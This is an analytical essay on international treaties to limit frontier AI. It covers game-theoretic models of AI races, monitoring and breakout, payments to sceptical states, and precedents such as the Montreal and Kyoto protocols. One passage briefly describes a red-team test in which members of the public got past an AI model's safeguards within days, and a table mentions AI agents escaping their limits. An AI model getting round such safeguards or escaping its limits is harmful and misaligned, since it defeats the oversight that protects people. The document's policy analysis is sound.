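Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, distinguish a sound agreement from a mere bet by whether everyone would accept it under at least one shared belief. In one of their examples, Ann and Bill bet on the price of oil because each thinks the other has the probabilities wrong, and no single belief would lead both to expect a gain. In another, an inventor who gives her company a 90% chance of success gets money from an investor who puts it at 30%. Both would still want the deal if they shared the investor's estimate.

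Suppose the worried government offers the sceptical one trade concessions worth 5 to sign the conditional limit. The sceptical government gains if the chance of the trigger is below 5%. If the worried government values a triggered halt at 200, it gains when the chance is above 2.5%. Both would sign if they agreed on any probability between those figures, so the treaty passes the test.

If the halt is worth only 60 to the worried government, that government gains only when the chance is above 8.3%. No single estimate of the chance would then give both governments a reason to sign, but both would sign because the worried government puts it at 50% and the other at 1%. The treaty is then a bet between them, and if the trigger is met, they lose 40 between them.

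A deal can pass the test on the basis of a shared belief that nobody holds. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that a bad deal can therefore pass if someone adds a far-fetched outcome in which everybody benefits. Considering only probabilities between the two governments' own estimates would prevent this. Gilboa and Samuelson also suggest, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, that the test may be too narrow for people who don't have precise probabilities, and most governments considering AI probably don't.

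Negotiators could ask sceptical governments what they would want to do if the trigger were met. A government that would want to halt is signing to protect itself against something it considers unlikely. If a government would still want to continue, it has signed because it expects the trigger never to be met, and it may leave the agreement when halting would mean a loss of 100.

### How a treaty would end

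In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None stated the conditions under which its purpose would be achieved and the treaty would end. They dealt mainly with how long the obligations lasted and how a dissatisfied state could withdraw.

Leaving these terms out of an AI treaty would not keep the parties' options open. Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can sometimes justify leaving. Finke thinks this exception might apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members.

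Finke compares several conditions for raising a treaty's cap on training computation. The easiest ones to check are poor guides to whether development has become safer.

| Condition for raising the cap | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Developers prepare to expand as soon as it ends |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Weaker models reveal little about stronger ones, and someone could cause an incident to keep the cap |
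| States have created a joint global AI project | Medium | High | A state whose participation is required could block it |
| Safety research and preparedness have improved enough | High | Medium | Nobody has agreed how much is enough |

Finke recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built leading AI data centre took to construct.

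This plan makes a permanent halt unlikely, which should appeal to people who think the risk is low. But it gives a lot of power to any party that wants the treaty to end, since that party could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of members might be enough to move to the next phase. The largest AI powers would probably insist on belonging to that group, so the problem could remain.

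### If experts never agree

A treaty that continues until experts agree has the opposite default. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and until the public firmly supported going ahead. More than 71,000 people have since signed it.

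The public is not close to meeting the condition the statement sets for it. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

The scientific condition could be even harder to meet. The words "will be done" seem to require experts to agree on how developers will behave as well as on what is technically possible. The experts would have to reach this agreement before anyone was allowed to build the system.

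Suppose "broad consensus" means that nine out of ten experts put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or less. On the invented panel of ten from earlier, only three do, so six more would have to change their minds. Two experts with estimates above 1% would be enough to keep the ban in place, and if they never changed their minds, it would be permanent in practice, even though its supporters describe it as temporary. Someone who thinks the danger is real might accept that, but a sceptic would have good reason to treat the proposal as a permanent ban when weighing its drawbacks.

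Sceptics who demand scientific consensus that AI is dangerous before any limits begin have the reverse problem. If experts never agree, that rule would allow development to continue without limits forever.

A council of experts could instead decide by a stated majority. If six of the ten had to put the risk at 1% or less, three more would need to change their minds. But Finke notes that governments may be more or less cautious than such a council, or give more weight to dangers such as mass unemployment, and may refuse to let it decide for them.

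The council could also judge specific achievements, such as mathematical proof that a system meets certain safety requirements. Practical tests are easier to pass but may give false reassurance. Finke describes an Anthropic experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours in total trying to make an AI produce harmful material. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when Anthropic opened a challenge to the public, several people beat it within five days.

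## When rival states must agree and judge the risk differently

A treaty limiting advanced AI needs the consent of governments that are competing to build it. Each may want everyone to stop but still have good reason not to stop alone, since it would fall behind and most of the danger would remain.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing makes a country more likely to finish first, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is ruinous for both. For two equally capable countries, A and B, the paper's formulas give these chances:

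| A | B | A wins safely | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 50% | 0% |
| Races | Pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Pauses | Races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Races | Races | 42.5% | 15% |

If A and B are both racing and A drops out, the risk falls by less than three percentage points, because B will probably finish first anyway. A's chance of a safe win falls by more than half. The risk disappears only if B stops racing too.

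A "pause" in this model is slower, perfectly safe development in which one country still eventually wins. The results therefore apply better to a temporary moratorium than to a permanent ban.

### When a joint pause is in each country's interest

The model has four variables besides the level of safety: the gap in capability between the countries, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and technological uncertainty, which makes the outcome depend more on luck. The table above assumes that there is no gap, the winner takes everything, and luck plays a fairly small part.

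Roussel and colleagues measure how bad losing control would be as a multiple of how good a safe win would be. If B pauses, racing raises A's chance of winning by 19.5 percentage points but also raises the risk of catastrophe by 12.3 points, so A gains from racing only if the multiple is below about 1.6. If B races, pausing cuts the risk by 2.7 points but lowers A's chance of winning by 24.3 points, so A gains from pausing only if the multiple is above about 8.9.

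These thresholds produce four strategic situations:

- **Preemption** (below 1.6 for equal rivals): both countries race, whatever they expect the other to do.
- **Trust** (1.6 to 8.9): each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it doesn't.
- **Safe Harmony** (above 8.9): each pauses even if the other races.
- **Subversion** (only with a clear gap in capability): the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it.

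In an example of subversion, the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries behaved alike. Under the paper's formulas, the leader pauses even if its rival doesn't once the multiple passes about 1.4, but the rival keeps racing until the multiple reaches about 3.6. A frightened leader therefore can't assume that pausing will persuade its rival to do the same.

A mutual moratorium is in each country's interest once both consider losing control bad enough. How bad they must consider it for the moratorium to be stable depends on the race, and this threshold is lower if the winner takes less or luck matters more. Cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold from 1.6 to 0.8, and doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect.

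Roussel and colleagues assume the 15% figure, basing it loosely on surveys, including Grace's, in which 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The figure is close to the mean in Grace's survey but three times the median. It also covers an irreversible breakdown of global institutions, so it is broader than AI catastrophe as defined here.

The next table shows how much depends on the 15%. It changes the risk from racing but keeps the speed advantage the same. (In the original model one number sets both, so a less risky race would also be a slower one.)

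| Risk if the winner raced | A joint pause is stable if losing control is this many times as bad as winning is good | A country pauses even alone above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any multiple | 0.7 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 1% | 38 | 171 |
| 0.1% | 387 | 1,738 |

Someone who thinks extinction is thousands of times worse than losing an AI race would pause even if the chance of extinction were 0.1%, while a government that thinks defeat by its rival would be nearly as bad as extinction might race even if the chance were 5%.

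*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler rule for the case where nothing happens if nobody builds superintelligence. If catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, racing against a paused rival is no longer worthwhile once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1 / (1 + k). This threshold is 10% if k is 9 and 1% if k is 99. The essay responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks deterrence fails unless the probability is well above 50%. Under this rule, he would be right only if catastrophe were less bad than winning is good.

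Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that the race is a problem of trust. They argue that the usual reasons for racing, such as the decisive military advantage superintelligence would bring, also imply a greater danger of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI.

Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium may be closer to being met than people assume, because public statements, polls and new safety institutes show growing concern. Two of the team belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. The evidence shows concern rising up to 2025, but the outcome in their model depends on how that concern compares with the prize for winning. A government can fear AI more and want to win more at the same time, and the team accepts that competition still dominates.

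### When the catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) finds almost the opposite. Once a race is under way, making the shared catastrophe worse doesn't deter anyone. As an invented example, suppose an advanced AI is worth 50 to the country that deploys it first, costs 10 to deploy and has a 90% chance of being safe. A catastrophe would cost each country 1,000.

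- Deploying first is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 10, or −65.
- Letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.1 × 1,000, or −100.

Deploying is a terrible gamble but still better than the alternative by 35. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 10,000, the two figures would become −965 and −1,000, but the difference would still be 35 because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same for both options.

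Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of AI values at which countries deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. In this example it runs from about 11 to 122. With the worse catastrophe it runs from about 11 to 1,122, so a greater danger makes the race more irrational without slowing it. Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything.

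Tan treats the rival's deployment as the default, so the calculation leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, which would be worth 0 to both countries. It also assumes that the rival would deploy at the same moment and just as safely. If one country's restraint delayed the first deployment long enough for safety research to halve the risk, waiting would be worth −50, which is better than −65, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

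Mistrust of the rival's safety work makes the problem worse. If a government thinks its own AI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, going first avoids an expected loss of 100, or 1,000 in the version with the worse catastrophe. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Under these beliefs, it gives the people most afraid of catastrophe the strongest reason to race. Tan notes that the heads of several AI companies have justified their own haste this way.

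Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a game in which both results appear. Two countries choose between steady and accelerated development of AI that matches people at most mental work. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost from the added danger. Suppose that finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second 20, that a country accelerating alone has a 75% chance of finishing first, and that the shared cost is 30. A's expected results are then:

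| | B develops steadily | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A develops steadily** | 60 | 10 |
| **A accelerates** | 50 | 30 |

If B accelerates, both countries bear the loss of 30 whatever A does. The loss therefore doesn't affect A's choice, as in Tan's model, and A does better by accelerating. If B develops steadily, the loss occurs only if A accelerates, so it deters A as long as it is above 20, which is what A would gain by accelerating alone. If the shared loss is below 20, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, even though both would be better off developing steadily.

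A verified treaty can therefore change what governments do without changing how much they fear catastrophe. When inspectors assure A that B is developing steadily, A compares 60 with 50 instead of 10 with 30. A promise from B doesn't give A that assurance.

Tan partly agrees. If monitoring shows that a rival can't deploy for a long time, the leader can put safety first. But as the leader nears completion, a country that sees it is about to lose may launch an unsafe system in a last attempt to win. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a share of the prize for whoever comes second. In the example with a value of 50, that share would have to be about 48% to keep either country from deploying before it was in their joint interest.

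Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, where human-level AI might arrive in any round. Cooperation is easier to sustain if its arrival is unlikely in any one round and steady development brings better returns in the meantime, because a country that cheats then has more to lose from the years of rivalry that follow. If both governments expect human-level AI within a year or two, the threat of future rivalry does little to deter cheating.

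### When governments put different odds on disaster

In all these models, both countries judge the danger alike, except in Tan's example of a government that trusts its own safety work more. Suppose two states are considering a treaty that works only if both join. It would remove 30% of the risk (r = 0.3), the loss from catastrophe would be 1,000 for each state (L), and the treaty would cost each 10 (C). A state that puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% expects a benefit of 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 30, for a net gain of 20. A state that puts it at 0.5% expects a benefit of only 1.5, for a net loss of 8.5, so it refuses.

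The worried state can offer to pay the sceptical one to agree. Any payment between 8.5 and 20 leaves both states better off by their own estimates. With a payment of 10, for example, the worried state expects to gain 10 and the sceptical one 1.5. By the earlier test, the deal is also more than a bet, because both states would accept it if they both put the probability at 8%.

The payment to the sceptical state could be money, trade concessions or a share of future AI profits. Paying in instalments while inspectors confirm compliance would be safer, since the state could otherwise take the full payment and withdraw. Advanced chips would be a poor payment because they would make cheating easier.

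The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe what a government really believes. A state that puts the risk at 3% would lose only 1 by signing, but it has an incentive to claim 0.5% and demand a payment of at least 8.5. Even a state that puts the risk at 10%, and would gain 20 without any payment, could make the same claim. If both governments believe the risk is 10% but hold out for payment, they may fail to sign a treaty worth 20 to each.

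Governments can also have reasons to exaggerate the risk. A country that is behind in AI would benefit if the leading country stopped, so the leading country may dismiss its warnings as a tactic. A government's actions are better evidence of what it believes than its speeches are. If it already accepts some disadvantage by limiting its own companies, it probably believes what it says about the danger.

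Conditional commitments also make it harder for a government to bluff about how worried it is. If it thinks a trigger is very unlikely, it should ask for little in return for promising to stop if the trigger occurs. If it demands a lot, it may be more worried than it admits, or it may distrust whoever would decide that the trigger had occurred.

A country with no advanced chips and no means of getting them can stay outside a treaty without much effect, but the United States and China are both necessary for now. Among the necessary states, the least worried can effectively veto the treaty. Without payments, a state that puts the risk at 0.5% will accept the treaty only if the treaty's cost to it falls from 10 to below 1.5. If its partner's estimate rises from 10% to 50%, the partner will pay more, but the sceptical state has no stronger reason of its own to sign.

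Each additional sceptic makes agreement more expensive. The worried state can compensate two states that put the risk at 0.5%, for a total of 17, but a third would raise the total to 25.5, more than the 20 it has to spend. Readiness obligations avoid much of this problem. An obligation that costs each state 0.1 and removes 3% of the risk is worth 0.15 even to the sceptics, so they need no payment.

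### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Governments that agree about the odds may still fail to cooperate if they don't know how far they can safely go. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, using experiments modelled on climate talks. Players almost always cooperated to avoid disaster when they knew the threshold that would trigger it, even if they didn't know how large the disaster would be. Cooperation collapsed when the location of the threshold was uncertain.

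In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested how much uncertainty about a tipping point it takes to make collective action fail. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the experiment. Players in groups of ten could each buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player, but if the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15. Players could discuss targets and make pledges before buying, but neither was binding.

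A group could buy at most 100 cheap chips and had to buy expensive ones if it wanted more. Each additional chip was worth €0.05 to its buyer, plus €15 times the chance that it prevented the disaster.

| Threshold | Chance that one more chip prevents the loss | Value to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 100% for the 150th chip | €15.05 | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 10% | €1.55 | 40% |
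| Between 140 and 160 | 5% | €0.80 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 3.3% | €0.55 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 1% | €0.20 | 0% |

A €1 chip is worth its price to the player who buys it only in the top two rows, which are also the only rows where any group succeeded. A chip is worth ten times as much to the whole group, at least €2 in every row, so the players in the other rows were in a prisoner's dilemma. The calculation also explains why uncertainty about the size of the disaster does so little harm. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the last chip needed to reach a known threshold would still save its buyer €15 on average.

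Hurlstone and colleagues ran a longer game with 240 people in groups of six. When players knew the threshold was $120, 90% of the groups contributed enough to reach it. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30% contributed that much. A warning halfway through that narrowed the range to $84–156 raised the share to 40%, and one that narrowed it to $108–132 raised it to 70%. With ten groups in each condition, even the rise from 30% to 70% could be due to chance, though the narrower warning clearly increased contributions.

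Barrett told Climate Central that scientists could never reduce uncertainty about the climate threshold to near zero. The wide spread of proposed limits on training computation suggests that the AI threshold is at least as hard to locate. Safety tests that narrow the range for AI somewhat might have little effect, like a warning that gives a wider range.

Other features of the experiments don't match AI. No player could win a prize by crossing the threshold first, so the temptation to defect may be stronger in an AI race. But cooperation is easier between two leading AI powers than in the laboratory, because each would receive about half the benefit of its own restraint, while a player in a group of ten receives only a tenth of the benefit of each chip they contribute.

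Unlike governments, the players knew the range and the odds within it. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, studies disagree about whether groups do even worse when the odds are unknown. The players also all accepted that a threshold existed. The finding about the size of the disaster is therefore encouraging if governments disagree only about whether losing control would mean extinction, but it doesn't help if one of them doubts that people could lose control at all.

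A treaty can, however, set its own threshold, such as a cap on training computation. The cap is an arbitrary measure of danger, but every party knows where it is. If crossing it reliably led the other parties to resume development, the penalty would be certain even though the danger itself wasn't. This would require the other parties to discover the violation in time to respond.

### Compute growth and the time left to respond

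Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the LessWrong essay, doubts that they could. He argues that any agreement near superintelligence would be very unstable because "breakout", a secret rush to take the lead, is too easy. Gan's model, published in November 2026, quantifies this concern for a leader and a rival six months behind.

The model tracks computing power, AI capability and safety knowledge month by month. It assumes that more capable AI speeds up research and that the rival also learns from the leader. A joint pause of 24 months cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, a pause of 36 months cuts it to 2.3%, and one of 48 months to 1.5%. These figures assume that both countries keep to the pause and that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere.

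Gan then asks whether both countries would observe a pause. In this part of the model, a pause that both observe is worth 2.5 to each country, and an open race is worth 1.0. A successful secret advance is worth 3.2 to the country that makes it, and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6. Without monitoring, both advance. If monitoring exposes a secret advance in time, the other country restarts and each gets 1.0. A 32% chance of timely detection is then enough to make cheating worth less than observing the pause, although a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

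"In time" means before a cheating rival catches up with the paused leader. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so it would take only 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Monitoring must therefore become more intensive, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. The cost reaches that limit at month 18.9, the latest review at which both would still choose to continue.

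| Change to the example | Latest workable review |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never workable |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months, not 6 | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | Month 10.8 |
| The rival has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never workable |

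Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and assumed that the leader would always need 12 months to gain a decisive lead by cheating. The 18-month length of an unrestricted race and its 75% risk from the leader's AI alone come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Month 18.9 therefore doesn't predict how long a real treaty could last. The more general result is that growing computing power shortens the time to respond even if the gap in capability stays the same. A treaty that also limited the supply of chips should give governments more time, but the model leaves out such limits.

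In the row with unequal control, the rival would gain less from the pause, so it would pay for less monitoring and have more reason to cheat. Both countries need the agreement to work, but here the least willing party's veto takes the form of a limit on what they can spend to protect it.

Greater danger doesn't always make the agreement stronger. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. If governments used the model's own figure of 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than restart and race against a rival that cheated. The rival would know this, so monitoring couldn't deter it from cheating. By month 6.1, safety research would have made a race survivable enough that the rival would believe the leader's threat to restart, and the agreement would be workable until month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a frightened government would need a penalty it was willing to carry out,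 such as cutting off the rival's supply of chips.

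## Earlier treaties made on contested science

Governments have sometimes accepted costly treaty obligations before scientists agreed about the danger. The best-documented case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Ten years later the United States resisted a similar treaty on greenhouse gases, although the science behind it was probably firmer. Each treaty's expected costs and benefits for Americans explain the difference better than the degree of scientific certainty does.

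### A treaty signed before the proof

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. European governments thought the evidence too weak to justify the expense and took only token measures.

The first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, required little more than research. It contained no binding cuts because, as Finke notes, its parties weren't sure enough to commit to specific measures. Its duties were much like the readiness obligations proposed for AI.

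Weeks later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. American and Japanese satellites had not flagged the drop because their computers rejected readings that far below model predictions.

The discovery of this "ozone hole" alarmed the public but didn't settle the science. Benedick (2005), the chief US negotiator, writes in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that might have natural causes. He adds that thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and that the models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions. In September 1987 governments nonetheless agreed to cut CFCs by half by 1998.

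About two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed, an Antarctic expedition announced that it had found high levels of chlorine and the worst ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs were responsible and that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere. The models behind the treaty had underestimated the damage, so in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000. The treaty's list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90.

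Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level without any visible effect on ozone. Then it passed about two parts per billion and the ozone collapsed. People who fear AI catastrophe can fairly cite this as a case where years without visible harm gave little indication of what would happen next. But the ozone layer could recover once emissions fell, so governments had time to correct a treaty that was too weak.

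### Why the United States led

Officials in the Reagan administration disagreed about the Montreal Protocol, and some opponents suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument. It found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controlling CFCs, by either industry or government cost estimates.

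*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reproduces US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits. On those figures, a government that gave the ozone theory only a 1% chance of being right would still have expected to gain from the treaty. Even if no other country complied, the estimated benefits to Americans would be $1,373 billion.

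The EPA counted deaths as far ahead as 2165, and giving less weight to the distant future would shrink the benefits. Even with a tenth of those benefits, the treaty would have been worthwhile for anyone who gave the theory at least a 6% chance of being right.

Costs were low partly because substitutes were already being developed. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had identified a leading alternative in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. American producers began to support international controls in 1986, and Europeans suspected that they had secretly developed substitutes.

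Benedick puts more weight on what happened after the signing. He says the targets were initially beyond the best available technology, and companies raced to develop alternatives once they knew the market for CFCs would shrink. Both accounts can be true, since a company with a promising substitute has more reason to welcome a treaty that creates customers for it.

The protocol also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. This gave those countries a reason to join and made it harder for producers to escape the limits by moving there. Developing countries got a ten-year grace period, but China and India joined only after richer countries set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

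### Why the climate treaty went differently

Like the Vienna Convention, the 1992 climate convention set general aims and reporting duties. It contained no binding limits on emissions, largely because the United States resisted them. In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol added limits for richer countries, which together had to cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012.

Before the Kyoto Protocol talks ended, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

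Sunstein compares the two treaties using estimates from the time. The last column adds the break-even probability, which is how likely the underlying science must be to be correct for a treaty's expected benefits to equal its costs, assuming the treaty has no benefits if the science is wrong.

| Treaty and who benefits | Cost ($bn) | Benefit ($bn) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, United States | 21 | 3,575 | 0.6% |
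| Montreal, United States acting alone | 21 | 1,373 | 1.5% |
| Montreal, world | 235 | 1,131 | 21% |
| Kyoto, United States | 325 | 12 | None high enough |
| Kyoto, United States acting alone | 325 | 0 | None high enough |
| Kyoto, world | 217 | 96 | None high enough |

The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer already assumed in their Kyoto estimates that emissions warm the planet, so more scientific certainty would not have made the protocol a good bargain for the United States. The problem was that it would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, mainly because it set no limits for fast-growing countries such as China and India. Kyoto therefore had a low r (the share of the danger removed). The Montreal Protocol had a very high r, since the EPA expected ozone loss by 2100 to be 50% without controls and 1.2% with the protocol.

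Britain and the United States provide further evidence that costs mattered more than certainty. In the mid-1980s both governments had access to the same ozone research. The United States, which had already given up most CFC spray cans, wanted the world to do the same. Britain, home to a major CFC exporter, opposed strict limits, and European leaders accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". The two countries swapped positions on climate. Britain's Kyoto target was fairly easy to meet because its emissions had already fallen, while the United States faced the highest costs of any country.

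Sunstein warns that two treaties are "only two data points". Skin cancer and a hole over Antarctica were also easier to imagine than a gradual rise in temperature, and spray cans were easier to give up than petrol. Magraw (2008), who led an environmental law centre, replied that cost-benefit analysis can't meaningfully be applied to climate change, and that far more activities cause it than cause ozone depletion. The Kyoto figures are fragile, since the estimated US cost ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits, and later studies found much greater damage from warming. But Sunstein's explanation requires only that American politicians believed at the time that the protocol was a bad deal.

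Every country that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol with a binding target met it, though several did so by buying credits. Sunstein had expected most EU members to miss their targets, because ten of the fifteen then in the union were well off course in 2003. Canada withdrew, and worldwide emissions kept rising, which shows that a treaty can do little about the danger even when every country still bound by it complies.

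The 2015 Paris Agreement drew in almost every country by letting each choose its own target. Even its procedural duties have proved hard to enforce. Finke notes that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their latest plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

### Three attempts to limit speculative harms

Ozone loss and warming were gradual changes that scientists could measure. Other treaties have dealt with more speculative dangers, and governments usually gave up little by signing them.

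The first treaty concerned warfare by altering the environment. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft secretly seeded clouds over Southeast Asia, hoping that extra rain would wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. Nobody established how much rain the seeding caused. In 1977 the United States, the Soviet Union and others signed a convention against hostile environmental modification with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. The negotiators' examples included artificial earthquakes and tidal waves, which no army knew how to produce.

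States gave up almost nothing by signing, because the convention did not restrict research or peaceful uses. No party is known to have made a formal complaint under it. The absence of known complaints is weak evidence that the ban works, since the ban mostly forbids things that nobody can do.

When the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned germ weapons, experts knew that germs could kill on a huge scale but disagreed about whether armies could use them reliably. The United States gave up little by accepting the ban, because it had nuclear weapons and had already ended its offensive biological programme in 1969. It also didn't want poorer countries to acquire a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons.

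The convention has no inspection system. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft the treaty, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

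Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose defence and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats. AI companies and their governments could raise the same objection to inspections. Finke counts 189 parties to the convention, and the United States and Russia still accuse each other of breaking it.

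The third case involves several private companies that planned in the 2000s to earn carbon credits by scattering iron in the ocean, so that plankton would grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Scientists disagreed about how much carbon would stay in the deep sea and how the iron would affect marine life. In 2008 the parties to the treaties on dumping at sea agreed that only legitimate research should go ahead, but their resolution was not binding. In 2012 a private project dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate off western Canada.

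In 2013 the parties to the newer of the two treaties adopted a binding version, which needed acceptance by two thirds of them to take effect. A decade later only a handful had accepted it. The duty would have been little burden, since there was hardly any industry to restrict, but few governments saw any urgency. States may also be slow to turn a declaration on AI into law, even if the obligation is easy to meet.

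### The treaties nobody signed

Any list of treaties leaves out most of the negotiations that failed. International talks on CFCs in the late 1970s produced no treaty, and if they had never resumed, few people would now cite ozone as a precedent. Such lists also omit dangers that governments discussed informally and then ignored. The share of successes among well-known treaties therefore overstates how likely a new proposal is to succeed.

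The Montreal Protocol also looks better in hindsight because the ozone theory turned out to be right. If the Antarctic expedition had found that CFCs weren't responsible, people might remember the protocol as an expensive panic. Signing would still have been sensible on the EPA's figures, because the possible loss was so much smaller than the possible gain. How the science turned out doesn't prove whether the signatories judged the risk well or badly.

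### How far the comparison with AI holds

| | Ozone, 1987 | Climate, 1997 | Biological weapons, 1972 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What people could observe** | An ozone hole with a disputed cause | Slight warming | Epidemics and weapons tests | Agents that escape their limits, but no catastrophe |
| **Substitutes** | Close to ready | Expensive | Nuclear weapons, for some states | Narrower AI, for some uses |
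| **Military value** | Small | Small | In dispute | Large |
| **Main cost of strict limits** | Replacing CFCs | Dearer energy, especially in the United States | A weapon that some states thought they could do without | Lost growth, medicine and power, especially for the United States and China |

The most serious difference is that AI has military value, whereas no country expected to dominate its rivals by making more CFCs. States have rarely kept to a ban on a weapon they thought might be decisive. In 1899 the major powers agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, after the invention of the aeroplane, Germany, France and Russia declined to sign. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that states may also break a ban they have signed if nobody can check whether they are complying.

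Substitutes for advanced AI are also harder to find. A refrigerator works much the same with a different coolant, but a government that wants AI to outperform its rivals' scientists and generals can't get that from a system designed to be less capable. If a treaty limited AI development, narrow systems for finding medicines could provide some of the lost benefits. The closest counterpart to DuPont would be a company that had a safer way to build advanced AI and would profit if a treaty excluded its competitors' methods.

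Montreal came 30 months after Vienna, which was fast for a treaty. But Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow between 20-fold and 180-fold in 30 months. Finke's plan therefore reverses the Vienna approach by setting limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later. That would protect people in the meantime, but Vienna was easy to sign because it set no limits.

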